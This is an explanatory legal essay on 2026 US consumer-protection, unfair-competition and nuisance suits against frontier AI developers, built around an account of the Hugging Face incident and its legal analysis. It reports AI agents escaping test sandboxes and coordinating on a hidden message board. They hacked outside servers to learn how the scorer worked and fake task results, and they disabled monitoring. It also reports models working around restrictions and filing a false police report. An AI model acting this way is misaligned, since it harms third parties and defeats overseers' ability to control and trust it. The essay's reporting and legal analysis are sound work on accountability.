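# Suing AI developers over safety under consumer protection, unfair competition and weapons law

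## The laws, the incidents and the lawsuits

In AI safety lawsuits, a public authority or a private group claims that a company broke the law by building, testing or selling AI systems without adequate precautions. Such cases multiplied in the United States in 2026. Most rely on laws much older than modern AI, namely bans on deceptive and unfair business practices and the doctrine of public nuisance. The defendants are frontier developers, companies whose AI models are among the most capable. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is a defendant in all of the main suits, and one also names Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies.

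### What the laws forbid and who enforces them

Consumer protection law forbids businesses to deceive consumers or treat them unfairly. The federal version is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, under which only the government can sue, through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The states have similar laws, which a state's attorney general (its chief legal officer) can enforce. Many states also let injured consumers sue.

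Deception and unfairness are separate wrongs. A deceptive practice is a statement or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A practice can be unfair without any false statement. Under federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Some states use other tests. So a developer that spoke candidly about reckless testing might avoid a charge of deception but still be charged with unfairness.

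California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), section 17200 of the state's Business and Professions Code, bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The plaintiff need not be a competitor. Because the UCL covers "unlawful" practices, a plaintiff can use it to sue over a breach of another law, even if that law gives the plaintiff no right to sue. Lawyers call this borrowing. The attorney general and certain local prosecutors can bring UCL cases for the public. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property.

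A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as health, safety or the use of property. Textbook examples are a blocked road and a factory that pollutes a town's air. The claim doesn't require anyone to have bought anything from the defendant, which makes it attractive to plaintiffs suing a developer whose software harms strangers. Public officials bring most of these cases. A private person can usually sue only over a special injury, meaning one different in kind from what the rest of the public suffered.

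Weapons-control law, the area furthest from consumer protection, consists of criminal statutes and export rules on biological, chemical, nuclear and other dangerous weapons, and on help or information for making them. Federal prosecutors can bring charges under the federal criminal statutes, but state attorneys general and nonprofits cannot. A plaintiff who wants to use those statutes against a developer therefore needs a civil route, and the obvious route is to borrow them through the UCL.

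A civil plaintiff asks a court for an order or money, and must generally show that its version of events is more likely true than not. Only the government can bring a criminal charge. It must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, usually including a mental element (the knowledge or intention the statute requires). A conviction can mean prison. One official may pursue both kinds of case. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, began investigating OpenAI, widened the investigation to possible criminal charges and then filed a civil suit, according to *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026).

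A civil suit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff alleges what it believes happened. A court has yet to test these allegations. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges its facts "on information and belief", the usual phrase for things a plaintiff believes but has not witnessed.

### The attack on Hugging Face

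The event behind the autumn's lawsuits began when OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well several of its models could break into software. The models worked as agents, carrying out their tasks through many steps without a person directing them, and each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI gave them weaker safeguards than its public products have because it wanted to learn what they could do. Much of what outsiders know comes from OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and from an analysis it requested from METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organizations.

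The trouble started on May 12, when an agent left a note for other agents during training in an internal service that stores software packages. Two weeks later an agent used the same service to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The next warning came on July 4, when heavy agent traffic knocked the service out, but the leaders who handled it did not grasp its significance. The security team rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the messages, and testing resumed. By July 8 the agents had a new message board and a new way to reach the internet.

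They then attacked other companies' systems. On July 9 an agent took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. On July 10 an agent found login credentials exposed on the internet for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By July 11 agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and over the next two days they spread across several of its clusters. They ran code on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's technical report.

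Published figures for the length of the attack vary with the starting point. The California Attorney General puts it at roughly two and a half days, which fits the time inside Hugging Face, from July 11 to July 13. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face dates the first recovered action to the early hours of July 9, which would make the attack about four and a half days long.

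The best figures for the number of agents come from METR and Redwood. They identified 1,200 agents that had used the message board, sending 70,000 messages in all, and found that 700 of those agents joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI supplied them with about 1,300 agent transcripts and asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, so their work offers little evidence about the weeks of missed signals before then.

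The attack on Hugging Face was a loss-of-control incident, meaning that AI agents acted outside the limits their developer set without a person directing them to. Impossible tasks seem to have played a large part. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks before the incident, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI names cheating as a primary driver. According to METR and Redwood, the agents had a way to produce the answer to any task within hours of finding one another, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could make it look as if they had reached those answers honestly. OpenAI's own version of the scorer did not check how an agent had reached its answer, so the agents gained nothing from the intrusion.

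Hugging Face found the break-in first, when its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged it. The company then used AI agents to reconstruct events from a log of more than 17,000 entries. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it knew that an autonomous agent system had carried out the break-in but not which model the system used. Forlini reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. On July 19, an internal alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity. OpenAI's investigators connected that activity to Hugging Face on July 20, and the company announced that it was responsible on July 21.

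Accounts differ somewhat on how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. According to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they had already been revoked. The California Attorney General goes further and alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company became aware of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. These accounts may be compatible, since the alert could have started an inquiry that the exchange with Hugging Face then settled. In all of them, OpenAI did not know for about a week that its agents had broken into another company.

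Two of OpenAI's findings about itself could be awkward for it in court. The company had tools to monitor models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that the monitoring system it had in late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, though July's version might not have done as well. OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT. California infers that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI has not conceded this, and says that the behavior was unintended and that the agents got out by chaining together previously unknown flaws.

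### What came to light afterwards

By the end of July, OpenAI had found more affected organizations and services than it first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). Between July 13 and 19, its agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Axios reports that in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

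More cases surfaced in September and October. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, later filed for four nonprofits suing the developers, lists four of them, citing press reports. OpenAI's agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library in one case and accessed an Australian government healthcare database without authorization in another. Anthropic's Claude submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police in the third and got around a paywall to reach vote-count data from the State of Georgia in the fourth.

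Anthropic published its own account on October 9, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It acknowledged that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, and that in most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations. The Philadelphia report, a false tip about an unsolved murder, was marked as spam and was far less serious than the control of another company's servers.

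The largest incident counts come from plaintiffs. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Readers can't tell from that figure alone how many of these incidents reached an outside system or did any damage. California also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of, and answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. The nonprofits' lawyers at Platkin LLP refer to reports that several developers were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar events, not all of which were necessarily confirmed as attacks.

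### The actions so far

| Date (2026) | Plaintiff or agency | Against | Legal basis | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1 | Florida | OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman | State consumer protection law; public nuisance | Returned to state court in September; state requested a temporary injunction on September 28 |
| September 30 (confirmed) | FTC | Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies | Consumer protection law | Investigation, with subpoenas issued |
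| October 14 | Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia | OpenAI | Mainly state consumer protection law | Eight separate suits in state courts |
| November 12 | Four nonprofits | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX companies | UCL | Newly filed |
| November 16 | California | OpenAI | UCL; public nuisance | Newly filed |

The earlier state suits are mostly about a product and the people who use it. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while the chatbot aided mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people toward suicide and drew in children. The state wants to hold Altman personally liable. According to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, OpenAI has said that its models repeatedly urged the people concerned to seek real-world support, and that it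 cooperated with the police over two shootings. By the time of that report, several states had jointly subpoenaed the company over the safety of its users.

Florida's lawyers drafted their complaint to keep the case out of federal court. It disclaims every federal claim and cites federal statutes only as evidence of public policy. The case still went before a federal judge, who sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

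The eight suits filed in October follow the same pattern. The states share lawyers and long identical passages, and their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also cite the Hugging Face attack, which had happened by then. Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Two weeks earlier, Uthmeier had asked for the temporary injunction in Florida on the ground that OpenAI had admitted it could not regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). Private plaintiffs have sued as well. Tech Justice Law, a legal advocacy group, had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California before it added four more on October 14.

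The FTC has not sued anyone over these incidents. It opened its inquiry in the summer and confirmed it on September 30, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

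The two November suits treat developing advanced AI as a legal wrong in itself. The nonprofits suing are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. According to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), they rely heavily on the developers' own warnings of catastrophe and want to halt work on advanced systems that could spread biological weapons and cyberattacks. The Associated Press also describes the request as a freeze in its headline, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* (2026).

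California's case is narrower, targeting one company and centering on a documented attack. The state alleges that OpenAI engaged in unfair and unlawful practices in handling the agents and deceived the public about the attack and similar incidents (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also argues that OpenAI created a public nuisance by putting critical infrastructure and the public at risk. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state was singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

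A defendant in California normally has thirty days to respond after receiving a complaint. In early December that deadline had not passed in either November case, so their legal theories had not yet had their first real test, a motion to throw the suits out.

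## The claim that developers deceived the public about safety

A deception claim against a frontier developer alleges that the company told people something untrue, such as that its models were safe, or that it tested them in isolation and watched them closely. The theory appeals to plaintiffs because a court doesn't have to decide how careful an AI developer ought to be. It only has to decide whether the developer met the standard it set in its own statements.

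Regulators have used this approach for years against companies with poor data security. In 2020 the FTC accused Zoom of advertising end-to-end encryption while keeping keys that could have let it access customers' meetings. Because the FTC could rely on Zoom's specific claim about its own technology, it didn't need a law on how to encrypt video calls. Zoom settled the case.

### The test for deception

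The FTC (1983) set out the three-part federal test for deception in a letter to Congress, usually called the Policy Statement on Deception. First, a company must have made a representation, left something out or engaged in a practice that is likely to mislead. Second, the FTC judges that conduct from the standpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. Third, the representation, omission or practice must be material, meaning likely to affect what consumers choose or how they behave toward a product.

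The FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone was actually deceived or that the company intended to deceive them. It considers the overall impression more than isolated words. If reasonable people could interpret a statement in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one, and misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough. But the FTC disregards unreasonable interpretations, and gives the example of a customer who believes that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

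It is harder to challenge a company for what it left out than for what it said. An omission is deceptive only if consumers needed the missing information to avoid being misled by something else, such as the company's other statements or their own reasonable expectations of the product.

The FTC presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety are material. Where no presumption applies, it looks for evidence of materiality, such as a consumer survey or a higher price for products with the advertised feature. It does not require separate proof of injury, because it treats a material deception as an injury in itself.

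State law is similar. Florida's statute requires courts to give great weight to federal interpretations of Section 5. Under the UCL, a practice is "fraudulent" if members of the public are likely to be deceived, and even a true statement can break the law if it leaves a false impression. Unlike in an ordinary fraud case, the attorney general need not prove that the company knew its statement was false or that any particular person relied on it. A private plaintiff, however, must have relied on the statement, as the California Supreme Court held in *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009).

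To see how the elements fit together, suppose a developer states on its website that "our agents are tested in sealed environments under constant monitoring", but the test machines can reach an internal server with an internet connection, and staff have left the monitoring software off for some tests.

The sentence makes two express claims that can be checked, "sealed" and "constant monitoring." An ordinary reader would take "sealed" to mean that the agents can't get out. The developer might reply that they escaped through a flaw nobody knew about, but good faith is not a defense to deception. The reply works only if a court reads "sealed" as a description of the design rather than a guarantee. "Constant monitoring" is harder to defend, since the developer could have checked whether its own software was on. If staff turned off the monitoring four months after the sentence was published, the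 claim was true at first and became misleading because the company left it up.

The second element depends on who reads the sentence. On a page that sells subscriptions to households, the words carry their ordinary meaning. In a document for security specialists, the FTC would ask what specialists understand, just as it judges a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. Security specialists may take "monitoring" to include automatic logs that someone reads the next morning. A qualification deep in a technical appendix might not keep the sales page from being deceptive, because reasonable consumers often read only the headline.

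The FTC would presume that the sentence is material because it is an express claim and concerns safety. The developer's best chance of winning seems to be rebutting that presumption by showing that customers chose on price and quality without considering its test machines.

### California's allegations against OpenAI

The statements that California challenges closely resemble the invented one. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, monitored its models robustly, and had sandboxes strong enough to keep the models from breaking out and doing real damage. The complaint's introduction paraphrases these assurances, but OpenAI's exact wording will matter a good deal because "our sandboxes are secure" and "we design our sandboxes to be secure" could lead to different results.

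The state alleges that, despite these assurances, OpenAI deliberately removed from experimental models the protections it builds into public ones, ignored or missed weeks of warning signs, and broke its own internal policies. According to an AI-assisted news summary, Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state says one of these policies, the Preparedness Framework, called for continuous, robust monitoring that OpenAI never put in place. The framework is OpenAI's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them.

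A published framework helps the state more than an internal policy does, because people outside the company can't be misled by a rule they never saw. A breach of an internal policy is useful mainly as evidence that some public statement was false. The state's best evidence on monitoring may be OpenAI's admission that it wasn't checking its models' written reasoning during the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Whether this shows deception depends on what OpenAI had promised to monitor, because a company can monitor network traffic, for example, without monitoring reasoning.

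California also relies on OpenAI's later disclosures. According to Boone, OpenAI said in early October that it had found that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models get harder to supervise as they become more capable. Neither disclosure proves that an assurance given in the spring was false at the time. They would be stronger evidence against any assurance that OpenAI repeated, or left on its website, after learning of the problem.

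California also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 losses of control but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). This is an omission claim, and the size of the gap does not by itself make the omission deceptive. If OpenAI presented the 27 as a full count, the omission could make its account misleading. The state's argument is weaker if OpenAI presented them as examples or was still checking the others.

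OpenAI's public reply deals mostly with what it did after the attack. In a statement that Smalley quotes, the company says it published reports, strengthened safeguards, notified the affected organizations and created a framework for disclosing further cases of misalignment, meaning models acting against their instructions or intended goals. That is a fair answer to the charge of concealment after July, but it doesn't address whether OpenAI had described its testing accurately before then. OpenAI's objection that California is singling it out doesn't address this either, because other laboratories' failures have no bearing on whether OpenAI's statements were true.

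### Florida's allegations about ChatGPT

The Florida Attorney General pairs OpenAI's marketing claims for ChatGPT with contrary evidence, but the evidence contradicts some claims much more directly than others.

The deception claim fits best where it concerns children. Florida alleges that OpenAI assured parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers while the free version had no age check. OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025, but they work only if the family links its accounts. Even then, the state says, parents get alerts only in "limited situations" and can't ask to see what a child has told the chatbot. The state also cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group whose researchers posed as teenagers. They typically got a brief warning and then a detailed plan for drug use, a restrictive diet or self-injury.

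The health claims also match the evidence against them reasonably well. Florida points to social media posts in which OpenAI promoted ChatGPT for managing one's healthcare, which implies that it helps. Florida then cites a study in which ordinary people who used AI got the diagnosis wrong just as often as people who tried to diagnose themselves.

Some of Florida's other evidence doesn't address the claim it is meant to disprove. The state disputes OpenAI's claim that its ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance" on realistic data science tasks, but it leads with a statistic that AI chatbots got about 45% of inquiries about world events wrong. That study covered several chatbots, and a system can be good at data analysis and poor at news. To show that OpenAI's claim was false, Florida would need evidence about data science.

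Florida also accuses OpenAI of concealing serious risks while marketing the product aggressively, according to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). The state's main example is GPT-4o, an earlier model. It alleges that OpenAI spent one week evaluating the model's safety and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted longer, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. A short test is not deceptive by itself, but it becomes so if OpenAI told customers that it had tested the model thoroughly, or if they would reasonably have assumed that it had.

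The history of GPT-4o could matter more to Florida's claim of fraudulent misrepresentation, one of ten counts in the case, according to PPC Land (2026). This older, judge-made claim generally requires proof that the defendant knew its statement was false and that someone relied on it. Evidence of internal warnings and of staff being overruled bears directly on what OpenAI's leaders knew.

Boone reports that when eight other states made similar charges in October, OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. Florida could accept that answer and still press its claim, because the two sides disagree about whether "safe for teenagers" promises more than the existence of some protections.

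### Vague praise, warnings and hedges

Many safety statements are too vague to be false. It is hard to imagine evidence that would refute OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission", for example. The FTC generally doesn't pursue honest opinions whose limits consumers understand, or obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously (known as puffery).

Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", which Florida quotes, also sounds like puffery, but context can make such a phrase deceptive. The FTC describes a seller who advertised a television antenna as an "electronic miracle". The agency rejected the puffery defense because the phrase lent credence to the seller's other, grossly exaggerated claims. Florida could argue that Altman's phrase similarly lent credence to advertisements in which ChatGPT diagnoses sick crops, fixes cars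 and advises on staff problems.

Developers can also argue that it would be odd to find they hid the risks of their technology when they have publicly warned about them for years. California itself says that OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Florida quotes a 2015 blog post in which Altman discussed how superhuman machine intelligence might wipe out humanity.

I think this defense is weaker than it looks, because a warning about AI in general doesn't contradict an assurance about one company's safeguards. A reader who learns that AI agents can hack computers has more reason to care whether the developer keeps its agents contained.

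Under the FTC statement, a seller who makes first contact through a deceptive advertisement may break the law even if the buyer learns the truth later. A small notice in the product may therefore not protect a developer. ChatGPT has long had a notice under its text box that it can make mistakes, but Florida complains that the advertisements had no such warning.

Safety frameworks are harder for plaintiffs to use because they contain conditions and escape clauses alongside real commitments. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Disputes can also depend heavily on a framework's wording. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released a model that reached the framework's "high" level of cybersecurity risk without the special safeguards the framework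 required against deception and sabotage. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026).

That concession could hurt the developer in a deception case, because a seller is responsible for any reasonable reading of its words that turns out to be false. But the claim requires that someone read the document. Few ordinary customers open a safety framework, and the specialists who do are the most likely to notice its conditions. A plaintiff will do better with a plain sentence from a product page that relies on the framework, such as "we follow strict safety rules before every release".

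### Whether customers care about harm to strangers

Deception law protects people who make choices based on a statement, which in this case means OpenAI's customers. Hugging Face's servers would have been just as exposed if OpenAI had published nothing about sandboxes. So the state has to explain why a customer would care that the company's experiments might injure someone else.

OpenAI has good arguments in its defense. It says the July incident did not affect customer data or the function or availability of its products, Xinhua reports. It also found that a model can be far less prone to attack infrastructure when it is set up as in the public ChatGPT. OpenAI can therefore argue that a subscriber who wanted help with a spreadsheet got what they paid for.

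Still, there are at least two ways to connect the experiments to the purchase. A business that lets an agent into its email and databases is trusting the developer's ability to contain agents, and a failure in the laboratory is evidence about that ability. Other customers may not want to fund dangerous work. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court let buyers sue over locks falsely labeled "Made in U.S.A.", although they had no complaint about how the locks worked. The court recognized that some people care how and where a product is made, and gave the example of buyers who want diamonds that did not fund a war. The case was about who could sue, but its reasoning applies here too.

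The FTC would add that companies usually advertise only what their customers care about. This argument is persuasive for a safety claim on a sales page, but much less so for one in a research post that customers weren't meant to see. A survey of business customers would be more convincing than any presumption about what matters to them.

### Research posts and *Kasky v. Nike*

Consumer protection law covers what companies say to sell things. The FTC (2016) limited its policy on misleading advertising formats to commercial speech, which it identifies using factors from a 1988 case against the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds. The company had paid to publish a piece about a medical study on heart disease and called it a contribution to public debate. The FTC refused to drop the case on that ground. A statement that discusses science can therefore still fall under consumer protection law, but developers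 publish a great deal of material that looks nothing like an advertisement.

California's leading decision is *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). In the 1990s critics accused Nike of tolerating abuse and low pay in the Asian factories that made its shoes. Nike defended itself in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued under the UCL and the state's false advertising law, alleging that Nike's account was false. Nike answered that it was taking part in a public debate.

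The California Supreme Court sided with Kasky by four votes to three after considering the speaker, the audience and the content. Nike was in business, it was addressing buyers or people likely to influence them, such as reporters, and it was making factual claims about its own operations to promote sales. The court did not decide whether the claims were true. The US Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it without ruling on the main question, and the parties settled. How far the Constitution protects such statements is therefore still open to argument.

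*Kasky* fits California's theory well. Nike's statements were about how it treated factory workers rather than the quality of its shoes, and OpenAI's alleged assurances are likewise about its operations. A post that announces a new model, tells readers how to buy it and describes its safety testing would very likely count as commercial speech. The invented sentence about sealed environments would be legally vulnerable in such a post.

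The result is much less certain if the same sentence appears in a paper on methods for testing agents, because researchers write such papers mainly for other researchers, although reporters and corporate buyers read them too. Safety frameworks raise a different difficulty because SB 53, California's frontier AI statute, requires large developers to publish them. A developer can therefore say that it was obeying the law and not promoting anything. That argument has limited force, since SB 53 also prohibits misleading statements about compliance.

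### Europe's rule on codes of conduct

Under Article 6 of the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005), a trader can mislead consumers by breaching a code of conduct that it has undertaken to follow. The trader must have said in its marketing that the code binds it. The commitment must be firm and verifiable rather than aspirational, and the breach must be likely to lead average consumers to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

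A promise such as "We will monitor every test of an autonomous agent" could meet that standard, but "We will strive to test agents securely" could not. The obvious code to invoke is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025 and Meta declined to sign. It is less clear whether a company's own safety framework counts as a code. The directive describes a code as rules for traders who agree to be bound, which suggests rules shared by several companies, but it also allows a single trader to be responsible for writing one.

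The directive is narrower than *Kasky* in some ways. It covers only dealings with consumers, so a bank that buys AI agents can't rely on it, and its preamble excludes material aimed mainly at investors, such as annual reports. American law can reach much the same conduct without a special rule. The FTC has brought dozens of cases against companies for falsely claiming to take part in privacy agreements between the United States and Europe.

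### Whether the theory punishes openness

California's complaint against OpenAI draws on the company's extensive safety disclosures, and the state says that its subpoenas added little to them. A company that describes its failures in detail may therefore give prosecutors evidence that they would struggle to get any other way, whereas a developer that publishes nothing about safety gives a plaintiff very little to quote.

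The law distinguishes between an admission and an assurance. A developer that truthfully says "Our agents disabled their monitoring last month" isn't deceiving anyone. Liability comes from an earlier promise that the monitoring was constant, which the admission helps to prove false. Staying silent doesn't fully protect a developer, because SB 53 requires large companies to publish some information and an unfairness claim doesn't require a false statement.

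The stronger objection is that deception law discourages specific promises. Promising "appropriate safeguards" is much safer for a company than promising "constant monitoring", but it is far less useful to anyone trying to hold the company to account. Privacy policies are a discouraging precedent, since many companies have learned to write them so broadly that they promise almost nothing. The European rule also tempts companies to be vague, because it exempts aspirations.

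Developers can also protect themselves by being more exact. A company could state that it monitored four-fifths of its agent tests last quarter, name the kinds it left out, and correct the figure when it changes. If the figures were right, a plaintiff would find that statement very hard to attack, and outsiders would learn more from it than from a promise of constant monitoring.

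## The claim that unsafe development is an unfair practice

A developer can face an unfairness claim even if all its statements are accurate. On this theory, a company wrongs people by exposing them to a serious danger they can't avoid. Prosecutors need the theory most when the harm didn't depend on anyone believing the developer's statements, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

The case for applying the theory to AI is that a frontier developer decides for itself how carefully to test an agent, but much of the danger from poor testing falls on outsiders who had no say. If the developer skimps, it and perhaps its customers get the savings. Customers have little reason to switch to a more careful rival, because the product they pay for still works. Competition therefore can't be relied on to correct the problem, which is the usual argument for letting a regulator step in.

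### The federal test

Congress banned unfair practices toward consumers in 1938 and left the FTC to work out what that meant. *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation*, a 2015 decision by the Third Circuit federal appeals court, traces how the FTC did so. In 1964 the FTC said it would consider whether a practice offended public policy, whether it was immoral or unscrupulous, and whether it caused substantial injury. In the 1970s it used its power over unfair practices to try to regulate children's advertising. This was so controversial that Congress asked the FTC to explain the limits of that power.

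The FTC replied in a 1980 letter that it would judge unfairness mainly by injury and would no longer treat immorality as a separate ground. Congress wrote the letter's test into law in 1994, in 15 U.S.C. § 45(n). Some states still use versions of the older test, which would help a plaintiff who wants to argue that a developer was reckless.

Under Section 45(n), a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC may treat established public policy as evidence of unfairness, but not as the primary basis for finding it. It couldn't find a developer's practices unfair just because government policy favors secure computers.

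Substantial injury usually means lost money, but the 1980 letter also covers unwarranted risks to health and safety. It excludes harm that is trivial or "merely speculative." A footnote adds that an injury can be substantial if it does a small harm to many people or raises "a significant risk of concrete harm." The attack on Hugging Face did concrete harm, since agents took over servers and the company had to find out what they had done. It is much harder to show that the danger of a future model helping someone release a pathogen meets this standard.

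When judging whether buyers could have avoided an injury, the FTC starts by assuming that they can protect themselves by shopping around. It steps in when a seller creates or exploits an obstacle to free choice. The letter concedes that people could avoid almost any injury, for example by hiring experts to test every product, but says that this may cost too much to be practical. A ChatGPT subscriber can't inspect OpenAI's test machines, and someone who has never dealt with OpenAI can't protect themselves by cancelling a subscription. OpenAI could reply that Hugging Face might have protected itself better, since an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet. That reply has some force against a technology company, but almost none against a person whose data the company holds.

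The third part of the test prevents the law from banning every risk. The FTC counts the benefits of a practice and the burdens of stopping it, including weaker incentives to innovate. A developer can argue that precautions raise prices and delay useful products, and the FTC has to take that argument seriously.

### Tractors, hotels and routers

The FTC applied all three parts in *In the Matter of International Harvester Company* (1984). The company had sold gasoline tractors whose fuel could build up pressure as it heated. If a farmer loosened the fuel cap on a hot tractor, gasoline could spray out and catch fire. The FTC counted 12 accidents with injuries among about 1.3 million tractors over more than forty years, or fewer than one per 100,000 tractors. One person died and eleven suffered burns, many of them severe.

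The FTC rejected the deception charge because of those odds. The tractors were reasonably fit for farm work, so the company hadn't implied anything false by selling them without mentioning the hazard. The FTC still found the company's silence unfair. It compared the injuries with the cost of the company's eventual warning campaign, which reached 630,000 tractor operators for about $2.8 million, or roughly $233,000 for each known victim. It thought that the injuries clearly justified the expense, and that a clear warning in the manual might have worked for less. It declined to put an exact price on a life, and said it gave consumers the benefit of the doubt in close cases.

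The farmers' manuals advised them to leave the cap alone, which would have prevented the burns. The FTC still found that the injuries were not reasonably avoidable, because the farmers had no idea how bad the consequences could be. One survivor had regularly loosened the cap to stop a hissing noise. The FTC issued no order, since the company had already warned its customers and stopped making gasoline tractors.

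*International Harvester* helps AI plaintiffs by showing that a rare accident can support an unfairness claim if it is severe enough. Its use as a model is limited, though, because the FTC had decades of accidents to count and the case was about a missing warning rather than a dangerous design. A farmer who has been warned can leave the fuel cap on, but a warning would have done much less for Hugging Face, which needed OpenAI to contain its agents.

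*Wyndham* is closer to the AI cases because it concerned computer security. Hackers broke into the hotel company's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, they took payment card data belonging to more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. Wyndham argued that a business doesn't treat customers unfairly when criminals victimize the business itself. The Third Circuit could think of no authority for that principle, and said that a company can be responsible for harm it should have foreseen, even if someone else's crime is the more direct cause.

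The court read section 45(n) as calling for a cost-benefit analysis, which weighs the probability and size of the harm at a given level of security against what stronger security would cost consumers. Wyndham objected that nobody had told it which precautions the law required. The court answered that a company has fair notice if it can foresee that a court might find its conduct unfair, and that Wyndham certainly had notice after the second break-in. The court didn't decide whether Wyndham's security was unfair.

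OpenAI is in some ways in a weaker position than Wyndham was, because its own agents, not outside criminals, carried out the attack, and it had weeks of warnings. But OpenAI has a better argument about the quality of its defenses. The FTC accused Wyndham of having no firewall at critical points and of letting a hotel system use "micros" as both username and password. OpenAI says its agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. That would account for the escape, but not for OpenAI leaving its tools for monitoring the agents' reasoning switched off.

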